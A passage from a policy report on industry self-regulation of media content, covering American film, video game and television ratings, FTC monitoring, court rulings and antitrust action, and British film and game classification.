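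No law requires a producer to submit a film for rating. The major studios submit theirs because they belong to the association, and others do so because many cinemas won't book an unrated film. Cinema staff enforce the ratings by checking ages at the door. The raters can also influence a film's content, because a producer who wants a milder rating has to make cuts. According to Renold's *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America*, most audiences saw the violent drama *Straw Dogs* with cuts that followed the ratings board's instructions.

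In 1970 Pennsylvania tried to give the ratings legal force by making it a crime for a cinema to advertise a programme as suitable for families based on an MPAA rating and then show anything unsuitable under the MPAA's standards. The law was probably aimed at trailers for adult films. A first offence carried a fine of up to $1,000, and a later one could mean two years in prison. The MPAA sued to stop the law.

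In August 1970 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ruled for the association in *Motion Picture Association of America, Inc. v. Specter* (1970). The statute did not define "suitable for family or children's viewing", and the MPAA had no standards that could supply a definition. Twelve people, four in New York and eight on the Pacific coast, watched films and graded them by their individual reactions. The judges also objected that the law punished only cinemas that showed rated films, so it discouraged cinemas from using the rating system on which it relied.

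South Carolina charged a 20% tax on admission to any film that the MPAA had rated X or had not rated. The Supreme Court of South Carolina (1984) struck down the tax because the legislature had given away its own power. The statute contained no guidelines for rating films, so a private association decided which films the state would tax. The court had earlier struck down, for the same reason, a safe harbour that exempted cinemas from prosecution if they showed films the MPAA had approved.

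Film ratings are judgements by a small group of people, and they were especially hard to write into law while the group had no written criteria. The courts could hardly have objected in the same way to a toy standard, which an engineer can read and apply. Securities regulation also differs, because the Securities and Exchange Commission can reverse the dealers' private regulator, whereas no public body in South Carolina could reverse an X rating.

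Neither decision bound the whole country, but they meant that a legislature that borrowed the MPAA's ratings risked having its law struck down, as happened in Pennsylvania and South Carolina. If it wrote its own ratings instead, it had to define unsuitable films more precisely than Dallas had. The ratings have therefore stayed private partly because the government could not easily take them over, whatever their quality.

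### Games under a deadline

Video game makers had no comparable protection in 1993, because the Supreme Court had not yet decided whether games counted as speech. That December, two Senate subcommittees held a hearing on violent games, chiefly *Mortal Kombat* and *Night Trap*. Harmon and Shiver (1993) reported that Senator Joseph Lieberman told the industry not to use ratings as a "fig leaf", and that Senator Herbert Kohl warned, "If you don't do something about the problem, we will."

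The Christian Science Monitor's *Video-Game Creators Draft Rating System* reported that about 200 industry representatives were expected at a trade show the next month to start drafting a rating system. On 3 February 1994, Lieberman, Kohl and a third senator introduced the *Video Game Rating Act of 1994* in the U.S. Senate, which would have created a federal Interactive Entertainment Rating Commission. According to ProPublica's *Video Game Rating Act of 1994*, a summary of the House version, the commission would first have worked with the industry on a voluntary standard and then judged whether that standard gave buyers enough warning.

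In March, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported, Lieberman welcomed the industry's pledges but promised to "keep your feet to the fire". By July the senators sponsoring the bill were openly offering to withdraw it if the companies policed themselves. Nintendo and Sega had been developing separate labels but had by then agreed to combine them into one system.

The trade association for the main game makers presented that system at a hearing on 29 July. Supermarket News' *Rating System Gets 2 Senators' Votes* reports that the senators praised it but were more critical of a rival scheme from the software publishers. They were therefore judging what the code contained as well as whether one existed. The association set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) to run its system, and Congress never passed the bill.

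The video game industry developed its code in about seven months, under a specific and credible threat. The timing is good evidence that the threat caused the code, since Sega had a rating scheme before the hearings but the industry as a whole did not.

### How a game gets its rating

Before releasing a boxed game, the publisher answers a detailed questionnaire and sends in footage of normal play and of the game's most extreme violence, sex and language. At least three trained raters watch the footage and agree on a category. The main categories are E for everyone, T for teenagers, M for players aged 17 and over, and AO for adults only. Short phrases on the box, called content descriptors, give the reasons for the rating.

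ESRB raters don't play the whole game, so they depend on publishers to disclose its content honestly. In 2000 the board set up an enforcement system of penalty points, fines and orders to correct mistakes. The system's weakness became obvious in 2005, when players unlocked hidden sex scenes in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The board changed the game's rating from M to AO, and the following year it raised the maximum fine for failing to disclose relevant content to $1 million.

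Publishers accept these duties by contract. The Entertainment Software Association's *Safer Internet Day* lists the remedies against them, which include pulling an advertisement and remanufacturing a product to correct its label. Console makers also require a rating before they allow a game on their machines, so a publisher that rejected the system would lose a large part of its market. In practice, the ESRB's rules therefore bind publishers almost as strongly as a legal duty would.

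The ESRB also bars companies from advertising M-rated games on television programmes if at least 35% of the audience is under 17, and in magazines or on websites if at least 45% is. Between July 2006 and December 2008 the board issued several hundred citations under its rules, about 80% of them for technical breaches. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found few violations of the audience limits, but considered the limits lax. For example, companies could advertise M-rated games on MTV's *Bully Beatdown*, which was popular with teenagers, because teenagers made up only 23% of its viewers.

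### The undercover shoppers

After the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999, President Clinton asked the FTC whether entertainment companies were marketing products to children that were unsuitable for them under the companies' own ratings. The FTC's *Commission Calls for Additional Industry Steps to Improve Existing Rating Systems*, published in September 2000, reported that companies had targeted children under 17 in marketing 35 of 44 violent R-rated films, 83 of 118 violent M-rated games, and all 55 music recordings with explicit-content warnings.

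The FTC urged the industries to impose sanctions for violations and said it would keep monitoring them. It did not ask Congress for a law, citing the First Amendment. Over the next 12 years, it sent children aged 13 to 16 into shops and cinemas without their parents to try to buy tickets and products rated for older audiences. The table shows the percentage who succeeded.

| Survey | M-rated games | R-rated film tickets | R-rated DVDs | Unrated DVDs | Music with a warning label |
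|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85 | 46 | – | – | 85 |
| 2001 | 78 | 48 | – | – | 90 |
| 2003 | 69 | 36 | 81 | – | 83 |
| 2006 | 42 | 39 | 71 | 71 | 76 |
| 2008 | 20 | 35 | 47 | 51 | 56 |
| 2009 | 20 | 28 | 54 | 58 | 72 |
| 2010–11 | 13 | 33 | 38 | 47 | 64 |
| 2012 | 13 | 24 | 30 | 30 | 47 |

The FTC's 2003 survey covered 899 shops and cinemas in 39 states, and its 2009 survey covered 1,250, with 250 attempts for each type of product. Parents drove the children there but stayed out of the transaction, and the children had to submit receipts. With 250 attempts, a result of 20% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the small year-to-year changes mean little.

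Until 2006 the children went to the nearest shop, but from 2008 the FTC assigned them to chains roughly in proportion to market share. This change may have sent more of them to big retailers with formal policies and so contributed to the fall from 42% to 20% for games, but it probably doesn't explain a fall that large on its own. The earlier fall from 85% to 42% happened entirely under the old method. The share of cashiers who asked a game buyer's age also rose, from 15% in 2000 to 80% in 2009.

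### Sales bans and the Supreme Court

While the FTC was counting sales, several states and cities tried to ban them, but federal courts repeatedly blocked these laws. Minnesota's law used the ESRB's categories and set a $25 fine for children who bought or rented games rated M or AO. The state lost in a federal appeals court in 2008 because it had not shown that the games caused harm. After the *San Andreas* affair, a bill in Congress would have set a penalty of $5,000 or 500 hours of community service for each repeat offence of selling M-rated games to minors. Game Developer reported that the bill also called for an FTC investigation of the ESRB.

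In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's 2005 law by seven votes to two. The law banned the sale or rental of certain violent games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the seven, held that games were protected speech and that a state could not create a new category of forbidden speech for children by extending the rules on obscenity to violence. The law therefore had to serve a compelling interest and be closely tailored to it.

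California failed both parts of this test. The psychological studies it relied on showed at most a correlation between violent games and small effects on aggression, and the state had not restricted equally violent cartoons and books. Scalia also cited the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) as evidence that the industry's ratings already helped parents, and he concluded that the small remaining gap did not justify a law.

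The voluntary code had thus helped to defeat the regulation it was meant to prevent. In his dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer noted that 20% of minors could still buy the games, and that at one large chain nearly half could. That chain was presumably Toys "R" Us, where eight of 18 attempts succeeded, too small a sample to carry much weight. Breyer also warned that the industry could slip back into its old habits now that the Court had reduced its incentive to police itself.

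When the FTC sent shoppers out again between April and June 2012, the figure for games was 13%, the same as before the ruling, and the figures for everything else had fallen. This is evidence against the idea, also suggested by economic models of self-regulation, that standards drop as soon as a threat recedes. But one year is a short test, since a retailer that has trained its cashiers and programmed its tills has little reason to undo the work immediately.

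### Why shops began to refuse

The FTC could publish embarrassing figures, but it could not order a shop to check a child's age. The table suggests that public monitoring may have been enough, though it does not prove it. In *FTC Survey*, the Entertainment Merchants Association, the retailers' own trade body, recalled that everyone had been "unpleasantly surprised" by the first results, which lends the idea some support.

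The timing is less favourable. The FTC's first report brought a threat as well as publicity. Vice-President Gore said he would seek new regulations if the industries had not adopted its recommendations within six months, according to Internet Scout's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2000). Yet in December 2001 the FTC found that retailers had changed little. Sales of games to minors fell most between 2003 and 2008, when legislators were passing or proposing bans. In 2006 the ESRB also launched a council of large retailers, which agreed to restrict sales and accept undercover audits twice a year.

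Music is the most useful comparison. The same agency sent children to buy albums carrying the record industry's explicit-content label and publicised the results in the same reports, but 72% of the children still succeeded in 2009. The label gave no age, and the industry refused to restrict advertising to children. Even retailers with their own age policies did poorly. Kmart's tills prompted cashiers to ask for identification when they scanned a labelled album, but two thirds of the children who tried to buy one there in 2009 succeeded.

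In 2012, Target refused all 37 attempts to buy M-rated games but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of the children who asked, although both ratings set the limit at 17. The chain was evidently able to check ages, and an FTC survey covered both products, so neither factor is likely to explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the games industry had got Target to take its ratings more seriously, through regular audits and a council that the chain had joined. DVDs had no equivalent system.

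The share of minors in the shopping surveys who could buy R-rated DVDs nevertheless fell from 81% to 30% across all retailers. So monitoring probably helped, and the procedures that shops had introduced for games may have helped too. It is impossible to say how much monitoring helped, because nobody surveyed a similar industry that the government was not watching. Cusumano and colleagues conclude, from a small sample that includes films and games, that self-regulation combined with a credible threat of government regulation may work best. The shopping surveys fit this conclusion reasonably well, provided that an industry also has someone to carry out the checks.

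The FTC won smaller concessions when its recommendations might have cost the industry money. Film studios sometimes cut a scene to obtain an R rating and then restored it on an "unrated" DVD. Among the 12 best-selling violent films released in both versions in 2007, the unrated disc outsold the rated one by about eight to one. After the FTC complained, the MPAA required packaging and print advertisements to disclose the original rating. It did not require studios to submit the new version for a rating, which would have let parents know what they were buying. The rule also did not cover radio and television advertisements, one of which promised footage "too hardcore for theaters".

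The FTC also wanted film ratings on the front of DVD cases. It tested the idea on 422 parents in shopping malls, showing half of them the normal case and half a version with the rating on the front as well. Of those shown the normal case, 55% remembered the rating correctly, compared with 78% of those shown the other version. Parents who saw the rating on the front were less willing to let a child watch one of the two R-rated films but more willing to allow the other. The change would therefore not necessarily have reduced sales, but the film industry had still not made it when the FTC reported in 2009.

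### Violence, random rewards and downloads

The most persistent complaint about both systems is that they are too lenient about violence. Critics of the film ratings say that raters gradually admit stronger material into the same category, which they call "ratings creep". This particularly troubled the FTC because studios advertised PG-13 films on children's television and had tested one on children as young as seven. The MPAA replied that PG-13 sets no minimum age and that parents should decide according to the child and the film. That describes the category accurately but does not address the complaint that raters now allow stronger material in it.

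Some parents also had doubts about game ratings. In an FTC survey, 36% said that the ESRB did a fair or poor job of informing them about violence, while 60% said it did a good or excellent job. *Congressional Senate Testimony from ESRB President Patricia Vance* had earlier defended the ratings as a source of information for parents. The ESRB responded to the survey by commissioning research and then publishing a short description of the content behind each new rating. It would not move the content descriptors to the front of the box, because it believed that buyers naturally look on the back for information.

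The ESRB was slower to deal with loot boxes, which players pay for without knowing which item they will get. When these caused an outcry in 2017, the ESRB said they were not gambling because the player always received something. The next year it introduced a general label for games with purchases inside them, arguing that most parents did not know what a loot box was. Parents could learn almost nothing about loot boxes from this label, since so many games sell something. The ESRB did not add wording for random items until 2020.

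In January 2025 the FTC acted directly on some of these sales, announcing a $20 million settlement that bars the developer of *Genshin Impact* from selling loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent. The FTC relied on its powers over unfair and deceptive practices and on children's privacy law. It did not need to take over the ESRB's ratings or decide which games were too violent for children.

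The ratings were still privately run in 2026. In June of that year the ESRB was still telling parents that 87% of under-17s fail when they try to buy an M-rated game in a shop. The figure comes from the FTC's 2012 survey, the last in the series. The board has said that it audits retailers twice a year, and its November 2008 audit found that they refused 80% of the time, which agreed with the FTC's results. That is a good reason to trust the board's figures from that period, but there has been no public survey since 2012 to check later ones.

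Checking shops also matters less now that many players download their games. The ESRB asks less of digital publishers, whom it "strongly encourages" to follow the advertising guidelines that bind publishers of boxed games. But it can correct a wrong rating in an online store quickly, without recalling any boxes. In 2009 the FTC found that all six retail websites it examined let customers buy an M-rated game with a gift card. Three of them asked customers to confirm their age, which a 13-year-old could do by clicking a button.

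Turner Lee (2024), in *Can social media companies engage in self-regulation?*, presents the film, music and game ratings as examples social media companies can learn from. A centre that promotes industry self-regulation paid for her work, but she concedes that social media companies differ much more from one another than film studios or game publishers do. The comparison is also difficult because a rating board can examine a film or a boxed game before the public sees it, while a social network's users add new material all day.

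## American television: a code ended by an antitrust suit and ratings written under a legal deadline

American television stations need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and must serve the "public interest" to keep it. Officials therefore have more power over broadcasters than over film studios or game publishers. From 1952 the broadcasters' trade association ran a code that covered programmes and advertising. One federal court ruled that the FCC had used the code to censor programmes, and another found part of the code illegal under competition law. Unlike the code, television's age ratings were written under a deadline that Congress set for the industry.

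### The code and its seal

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), then called the National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters, published *The Television Code* (1952). It covered decency, children, news, religion and controversial issues, and had rules on which advertisers to accept and how long commercials could run. The NAB revised it often, and *The Television Code* (1975) was the eighteenth edition.

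Any station could subscribe to the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) code, whether or not it was a member. Judge Harold Greene (1982), in *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*, reported that more than 65% of commercial stations subscribed in 1978, and that they accounted for an estimated 85% of viewing. Subscribers could display a "Seal of Good Practice". The NAB monitored them and, after a formal hearing, could suspend a station, which then lost the seal.

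The code had a stronger hold on advertisers than this penalty suggests. Few viewers can have chosen a programme by its seal, but the NAB itself said that national advertisers needed to comply with the code to get onto the networks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (1979) added that over 93% of network affiliates in the fifty largest markets subscribed to the code, so a company with a non-compliant commercial had few other places to take it.

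The table gives the hourly limits in the code's 1981 edition, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia appended to its *Final Judgment* (1982). The limits cover commercials and most other material outside the programmes, such as promotional announcements.

| Period | Network affiliates (minutes per hour) | Independent stations (minutes per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Prime time | 9½, plus ½ for promotions if needed | 14 |
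| Children's programmes, weekends | 9½ | 9½ |
| Children's programmes, weekdays | 12 | 12 |
| All other time | 16 | 16 |

The limits on advertising time were strict for network affiliates in prime time, when advertising earned the most. They either spared the largest audiences more commercials or kept the most valuable minutes scarce.

### The family viewing hour

In June 1974 a House committee told the FCC to report by the end of the year on what it was doing to protect children from violence and obscenity on television. The FCC's staff suggested formal steps, such as proposing rules. The chairman, Richard Wiley, thought many of these would raise constitutional problems and conflict with a statute that bars the FCC from censoring broadcasts. He decided to press the networks to regulate themselves.

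In *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. American Broadcasting Co., Inc*, Judge Joseph Sneed (1979) described what followed. In October Wiley told broadcasters in Illinois that if self-regulation failed, the government might have to act "whether you like it or whether I like it". In November he met the presidents of the three networks in his office for two hours and urged them to move programmes that might harm children to a later hour in the evening. He remarked that the FCC could encourage compliance by adding questions about such scheduling to its licence renewal forms. Wiley refused a former commissioner's request to let representatives of the public observe any further meetings.

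At the end of December the president of CBS proposed that the NAB write a family hour into its code, and within ten days NBC and ABC had announced similar policies. Wiley, who had to report to Congress in February, asked whether the NAB could approve the change before its April convention. The NAB announced the amendment in April. It barred stations from showing entertainment "inappropriate for viewing by a general family audience" during the first hour of network prime time or the hour before it. Stations could make occasional exceptions if they warned viewers.

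Writers, directors and actors sued, as did Tandem Productions, which made *All in the Family* and wanted CBS to move the show back into the family hours. Judge Warren Ferguson (1976), in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC*, found that the FCC had pressured the networks and the NAB into a policy they did not want. The First Amendment normally restrains only the government, but he held that it applied here because the broadcasters had become "surrogates" for government policy. He ruled that the FCC could make suggestions but could not back them with threats. He also found that it had made policy in private, without giving the public the notice and chance to comment that the law requires.

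In this report's terms, Ferguson found that the FCC had co-opted the NAB's code. Each station could still follow the family hour, as long as it decided to do so for itself. That condition is hard for a collective code to meet, because such a code works by getting firms to give up some of their independence. The NAB had made subscription compulsory for its members in April 1976 and dropped the requirement three months after the ruling. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one.

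Ferguson also held that the networks and the NAB might owe damages, while sovereign immunity protected the government from paying any. A firm that gave in to an official's threat could therefore have had to pay damages for doing so.

The appeals court set this judgment aside in 1979. Sneed doubted Ferguson's basic premise that programming decisions belong to individual stations, because the FCC already limited their choices in areas such as indecent language. He said regulators commonly apply informal pressure and that people tend to call it leadership when they like the outcome. But he did not rule that Wiley had acted lawfully. The court sent the claims against the government to the FCC to decide first and put those against the broadcasters on hold.

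This left the FCC to judge its own former chairman. Sneed thought the agency would be more candid if asked to reflect on its conduct than if forced to defend itself in a lawsuit. That seems optimistic, especially since Ferguson had already heard the witnesses.

Ferguson's ruling is weak authority on when official pressure becomes censorship, because the appeals court vacated it. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) is much stronger authority. In that case the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The regulatory threat that makes a code work in the economists' models can therefore make a code about speech unlawful. The senators who threatened the games industry in 1993 took less legal risk, because they made their threat in public and put it in a bill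 that Congress could debate.

### Advertising limits and competition law

In June 1979 the Justice Department sued the NAB over three sets of advertising rules. The first limited advertising time per hour, and the second limited the number of breaks in a programme and the number of announcements in a row. The third barred advertisers from promoting two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds. The department argued that competing stations had suppressed price competition by agreeing to restrict the supply of advertising time.

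Greene ruled in March 1982, before any trial, that the rule on two products was illegal. Under the rule, a company that sold both soap and dog food could not divide a 30-second commercial between them, so it had to buy a full minute. The extra half-minute could cost well over $100,000 on a popular network programme. A small company with one established product was even worse off, because it could not use a few seconds of its existing commercial to introduce a second product.

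The hourly limits were harder to judge because airtime is finite and the FCC's licensing policy already discouraged excessive advertising, so time might have been just as scarce without the code. Greene wanted a trial to determine whether the limits had raised prices by more than a trivial amount. He also wanted evidence on the restrictions on breaks. The parties settled before trial, and no court decided whether these limits were illegal.

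Greene rejected the NAB's main defences, for reasons that apply well beyond television. The NAB called its code voluntary. He replied that price-fixing agreements are almost always voluntary too, in the sense that no court will enforce them, and that the NAB backed its rules with monitoring and the threat of suspension. An NAB official had said that the mere power to drop a station made other stations comply.

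The NAB also argued that viewers benefited from fewer commercials. Greene answered that this would not matter even if true. Under a 1978 Supreme Court decision about engineers who refused to bid against one another, a court looks only at how an agreement affects competition. Only Congress can decide that another public interest should come first.

The NAB's final argument, a better one, was that the government had approved the code. The FCC had mentioned stations' compliance favourably when renewing licences, and in 1974 it had said the code's limits for children's programmes were comparable to those it would have considered imposing itself. Greene deferred the question of how much weight these statements deserved until trial, but he held that only Congress could grant immunity from competition law.

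An industry can therefore adopt a rule that one agency wants and be sued by another. The FCC had obtained limits on advertising without writing them, and the broadcasters had taken the legal risk. That risk is greatest for a code that restricts what its members sell, which is a problem for AI developers that hope to lawfully agree on restraint. A code that only labels products is much safer. The Justice Department did not object to the NAB's rules on programmes.

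Greene also discussed the NAB's motives. Its manual described self-regulation as "insurance" for broadcasters' profits, and code officials had said that a proposed reduction in prime time offered "obvious revenue opportunities for all". Other NAB officials swore that they had acted only for viewers, and both accounts could be partly true.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered the agreed judgment in November 1982. The judgment cancelled all three sets of rules and barred the NAB from adopting similar ones for ten years. Individual stations could still limit their own advertising, and broadcasters could lobby together for a law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982) called these terms virtually the same as those the department could have expected from winning at trial, and noted that the rest of the code would be unaffected.

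The NAB nevertheless gave up the whole code. Minow and Minow write that it agreed to do so in the settlement, but the judgment did not require it to. With the claims over the family hour still unresolved, the association may have seen little to gain from enforcing rules on programmes.

### Advertising after the code

Edward Fritts, the NAB's president, said the public was the loser, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (3)* (1982). The evidence that the public lost is thin. Minow and Minow say the case discouraged broadcasters from regulating themselves, and cite an unpublished paper by Lynda Maddox and Eric Zanot on what happened to advertising. That paper dates from August 1983, nine months after the judgment, which is too soon to show a lasting effect.

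Long-term changes in the amount of advertising would be hard to attribute to the code's end. The FCC dropped its own advertising guidelines for television in 1984, so either change could have caused a later increase. Cable television was also giving viewers more choice, and the government had predicted that this would restrain advertising at least as well as the code did.

Some of the limits returned as law. In 1990 Congress capped advertising in children's programmes at 12 minutes an hour on weekdays, the same as the code, and at 10½ minutes at weekends, one minute more than the code. The FCC still enforces the cap, which also binds stations that would never have subscribed to the code. TV Tech's *Entravision Settles with FCC Over Kidvid Violations* describes a station that ran 15 minutes and 45 seconds of commercials an hour during *Pokémon*. In July 2025 Univision paid $300,000 over the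 broadcasts, and Entravision, the station's owner, later accepted a two-year compliance plan.

### Ratings by a statutory deadline

The Telecommunications Act of February 1996 gave the television industry one year to produce ratings that the FCC found acceptable. If the industry failed, the FCC would write guidelines for rating sexual, violent and indecent material, based on advice from a committee it appointed of parents, broadcasters, producers and others. The Act also required new television sets with screens of 13 inches or more to include a "V-chip", which lets parents block programmes by their rating.

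This threat was much clearer than Wiley's, since the industry knew both the deadline and the consequence of missing it. But it was milder than it might seem, because the FCC's guidelines would have been recommendations and the Act did not require anyone to rate a programme. It required only that broadcasters transmit any rating they gave, so that the chip could read it.

In December 1996 an industry group led by Jack Valenti, the head of the film studios' association, proposed six age categories modelled on the film ratings. Parents' groups objected that a category such as TV-PG did not show whether a programme contained violence, sex or bad language. Parents therefore could not block only violent programmes.

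The following July most of the industry agreed to add letters for each kind of content, although NBC refused to use them. The industry also gave outsiders five of the 24 seats on the board that monitors the ratings. In return, several leading members of Congress agreed to hold off on further television legislation while the system became established. The FCC accepted the revised ratings in March 1998 and never appointed the committee.

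The industry offered a minimal system and improved it only when critics threatened to hold out for more, much as the models predict. The FCC's power to reject the first proposal probably mattered more than the deadline, because it kept the industry under pressure after the year ended.

The ratings count as retained because the industry still writes and applies them, even though federal law requires television sets to read them. Film studios submit their films to a separate board, but networks and producers generally rate their own programmes. They have a reason to be lenient, since a stricter rating may put off advertisers. In 2019 Congress ordered the FCC to review the system, and the FCC's staff found that the monitoring board was not accessible or transparent enough. They urged the board to hold public meetings, report on the complaints it received and consider spot checks of ratings,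 but left the industry in charge of the ratings.

### The 2026 inquiry

On 22 April 2026 the FCC asked the public whether the ratings needed to change. TV Tech's *FCC'S Media Bureau Seeks Comments on Children's Programming Ratings* reports that the FCC raised "ratings creep", consistency across streaming services and the monitoring board's openness, and asked whether more faith-based organisations should take part. In the notice's most disputed passage, the FCC complained that the industry was rating programmes with transgender or non-binary themes as suitable for young children without telling parents about those themes.

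More than 31,000 comments followed. Thirteen Republican state attorneys general wanted to scrap the ratings and let viewers rate programmes instead, according to TV Tech's *Free Press Argues FCC Lacks Authority to Regulate Children's Programming Ratings*. Free Press, a public interest group, argued that Congress had given the FCC no role once the industry produced its own ratings. In TV Tech's *NAB, MPA and NCTA Defend Current TV Ratings System*, the trade bodies for broadcasters, film studios and cable companies praised the ratings but avoided the question about transgender content. Many of their members depend on the FCC for licences or other approvals, which may explain why they avoided it.

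Sixty-eight House Democrats told the FCC that it lacked authority to prescribe guidelines for the ratings (Winslow, 2026, *House Dems \`Strongly Oppose’ FCC Attempts to \`Censor’ Transgender Content*). In July, 47 House Republicans urged it to act (Winslow, 2026, *House Republicans Urge FCC to Require Create LGBTQ+ Content Labels*). The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, answered the Democrats in September, saying that the purpose of their effort was "keeping parents in the dark" (Hearn, 2026, *Carr Slams House Democrats Opposed to Alerting Parents to LGBTQ Content*).

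Free Press seems to have the better legal argument. The Act let the FCC write guidelines only if the industry failed to produce acceptable ratings, and the FCC accepted the industry's system in 1998. Congress also ruled out ratings based on political or religious content. Carr says that parents have a right to know about "controversial gender identity ideologies" (Jacobson, 2026, *Carr Slams D.C. Democrats Over TV Gender Identity Concerns*). A label for an ideology looks much more political than one for violence or bad language.

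But the FCC can influence the ratings without legal power over them, because it still controls broadcasters' licences. In a separate dispute in November 2026, a court issued an injunction against the FCC's early review of licences held by Disney, which owns ABC. *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* (Butts, 2026) reports that Carr did not back down. Carr has at least raised the issue of ratings in a public notice, which avoids the secrecy that Ferguson criticised in 1976. If the industry now adds the label, opponents could still argue that it did so out of fear for its licences.

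## Britain, Germany and South Korea: ratings shared between industry and state

In Britain, a shop that sells an 18-rated film or game to a child commits a crime, even though a private body chose the rating. American film and game ratings have no such legal force. German states turn the ratings of two industry bodies into official decisions, while South Korea has moved from state classification towards private bodies and app stores. The British regulator Ofcom closed another body six years after designating it, which helps explain why the others have lasted.

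### Film ratings that councils chose to follow

The Cinematograph Act 1909 gave local councils the power to license cinemas. It was originally meant to reduce the risk of fire, since early film stock and the limelight used in projection were both hazardous. But councils soon used their licences to control what cinemas showed, and their standards varied widely.

In 1912 the film industry set up the British Board of Film Censors, now the British Board of Film Classification, to bring some consistency to film censorship. Terra Media's *British film and video censorship and classification* describes it as a trade body, run by an association of film manufacturers and intended to avert statutory censorship. Statutory censorship was a credible threat because a royal official already censored plays before they were performed, and did so until 1968.

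The BBFC started with two examiners and two certificates, and distributors have always paid it a fee for each film. No law made councils follow its decisions, but according to the board they have generally done so since the mid-1920s, presumably to avoid having to review every film themselves.

Councils rely on the board, a private body, for cinema ratings, but they still make the final decision. They can pass a film that the board has rejected, ban one that it has passed, or change the cuts or age rating it has set. A cinema that ignores an age limit risks losing its licence.

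### How a failed voluntary scheme led to designation

Video recorders reached Britain in 1978, when no law governed what distributors could release on tape. According to the BBFC's *The Video Recordings Act*, the major film companies held back at first because they feared losing cinema revenue. Smaller distributors filled the gap with cheap horror and pornography, including films the BBFC had cut or rejected for cinemas. In 1982, titles such as *Cannibal Holocaust* and *The Driller Killer* caused an outcry, and advertising that seemed meant to offend made it worse.

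The board responded with a voluntary scheme for rating videos. The major companies, which were by then releasing their own films on tape, willingly joined, but smaller distributors did not have to, and the worst videos stayed in shops. Suijs and Wielhouwer's suggestion that a code may need only the market leaders fails in cases like this, where smaller firms caused the trouble.

Prosecution didn't solve the problem either. The Director of Public Prosecutions listed videos he thought might be obscene, which became known as the "video nasties". Prosecutors could act only after a video's release, when many copies were already in people's homes, and one court might clear a film that another had found obscene.

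In 1984 Parliament passed the Video Recordings Act, which made it a crime, with some exemptions, to supply an unrated video, or to supply an age-restricted one to someone too young for it. The Home Secretary designated the board as the rating authority, and it began this work in 1985. Distributors had until September 1988 to obtain ratings for everything already in circulation. The table shows what changed, using the text of the *Video Recordings Act 1984* as it stood in November 1994.

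| | Voluntary video scheme | After designation |
|---|---|---|
| Who submits videos | Distributors that choose to | All distributors, unless the work is exempt |
| Penalty for selling an unrated video | None under the scheme | Criminal prosecution |
| Criteria | The board's own | The board's own, within a test set by Parliament |
| Fees | The board decides | A minister must approve the tariff |
| Appeals | No legal requirement | A minister must be satisfied with the arrangements before designating the board |
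| Reporting | No legal requirement | Annual report and accounts, which go to Parliament |
| Replacing the board | A matter for the industry | A minister may designate another body, unless either House of Parliament objects within 40 days |

The industry still pays for the board, but it can no longer dismiss it or ignore it. The Act also supplies much of what American judges had found missing when Pennsylvania and South Carolina wrote film ratings into law, namely a statutory standard and a public authority able to intervene. (A British court could not have struck down the Act for lacking them.)

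The statutory standard was brief at first, telling the board to pay special regard to the likelihood that people would watch a video at home. The murder of the toddler James Bulger in 1993 increased public concern about violent media, and Parliament then added a test of harm. The board must now pay special regard to any harm that a work may cause to its viewers or, through their behaviour, to society. The Act lists the relevant subjects, including crime, illegal drugs, violence and sex.

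The BBFC says that it already considered these things and that the new test merely clarified its task. In 1995 it gained the power to review its older decisions under the new test, and it says it has not needed to use that power. This fits its account, but a body reluctant to admit that its earlier ratings were wrong would probably say the same. Either way, Parliament now sets the aims of an organisation that the film industry founded, so the board's video work is a clear case of co-option.

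Much of the board's work remains voluntary. Since 2008 it has encouraged video-on-demand services to use its ratings, but they are not obliged to. The law therefore requires a rating for a film on disc but may not require one for the same film on a streaming service. Even as discs declined, the government extended the legal requirement in 2014 by removing the exemption for music, sports and documentary videos with content that would earn a rating of 12 or above.

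### Two labels on video games

The Video Recordings Act also covered some video games, as a 1994 change made clearer. Games with gross violence, sexual activity or certain other content needed a rating from the board. Publishers could label the rest under Pan European Game Information (PEGI), a voluntary industry system that began in 2003. The Video Standards Council, a British body, examined games for PEGI together with a Dutch institute.

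In 2007 the board classified 262 games and PEGI rated 1,130. The council passed another 101 games to the board, 50 because the Act required it and 51 because they contained film material. The board rated 29 of those 50 games for ages 18 and over, 19 games for 15 and over, and two for 12 and over. The content that brought a game under the Act was evidently a poor guide to the age the game would suit.

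The prime minister asked Tanya Byron, a clinical psychologist, to review the risks that games and the internet posed to children. Her March 2008 report found the two sets of labels confusing. According to MCV's *Byron review the highlights*, she recommended a hybrid system with the board's symbols on the front of every box and PEGI's on the back. The legal duty to obtain a rating would cover all games for players aged 12 and over.

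At first the government also preferred the hybrid, but it consulted on three alternatives: making the board the only rating body, giving PEGI ratings legal force, or leaving the law alone and asking shops to sign a voluntary code. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to a Consultation on options for a strengthened video games* (2009) estimated what each would cost publishers per year, based on the games released in 2007.

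| Option | Rating fees (£ million) | Paperwork and packaging (£ million) | Total (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 3.74 | 1.91 | 5.65 |
| Board only | 4.45 | 2.77 | 7.22 |
| PEGI with legal force | 3.92 | 1.53 | 5.44 |
| Voluntary code for shops | 1.97 | 1.53 | 3.50 |

The government chose PEGI partly because it would burden publishers less than the other two statutory options. That was true, but PEGI would have cost only about £207,000 a year less than the hybrid, a difference of under 4%. The department also wrote that PEGI had the lowest fees after the voluntary code, but in its own figures the hybrid's fees were lower.

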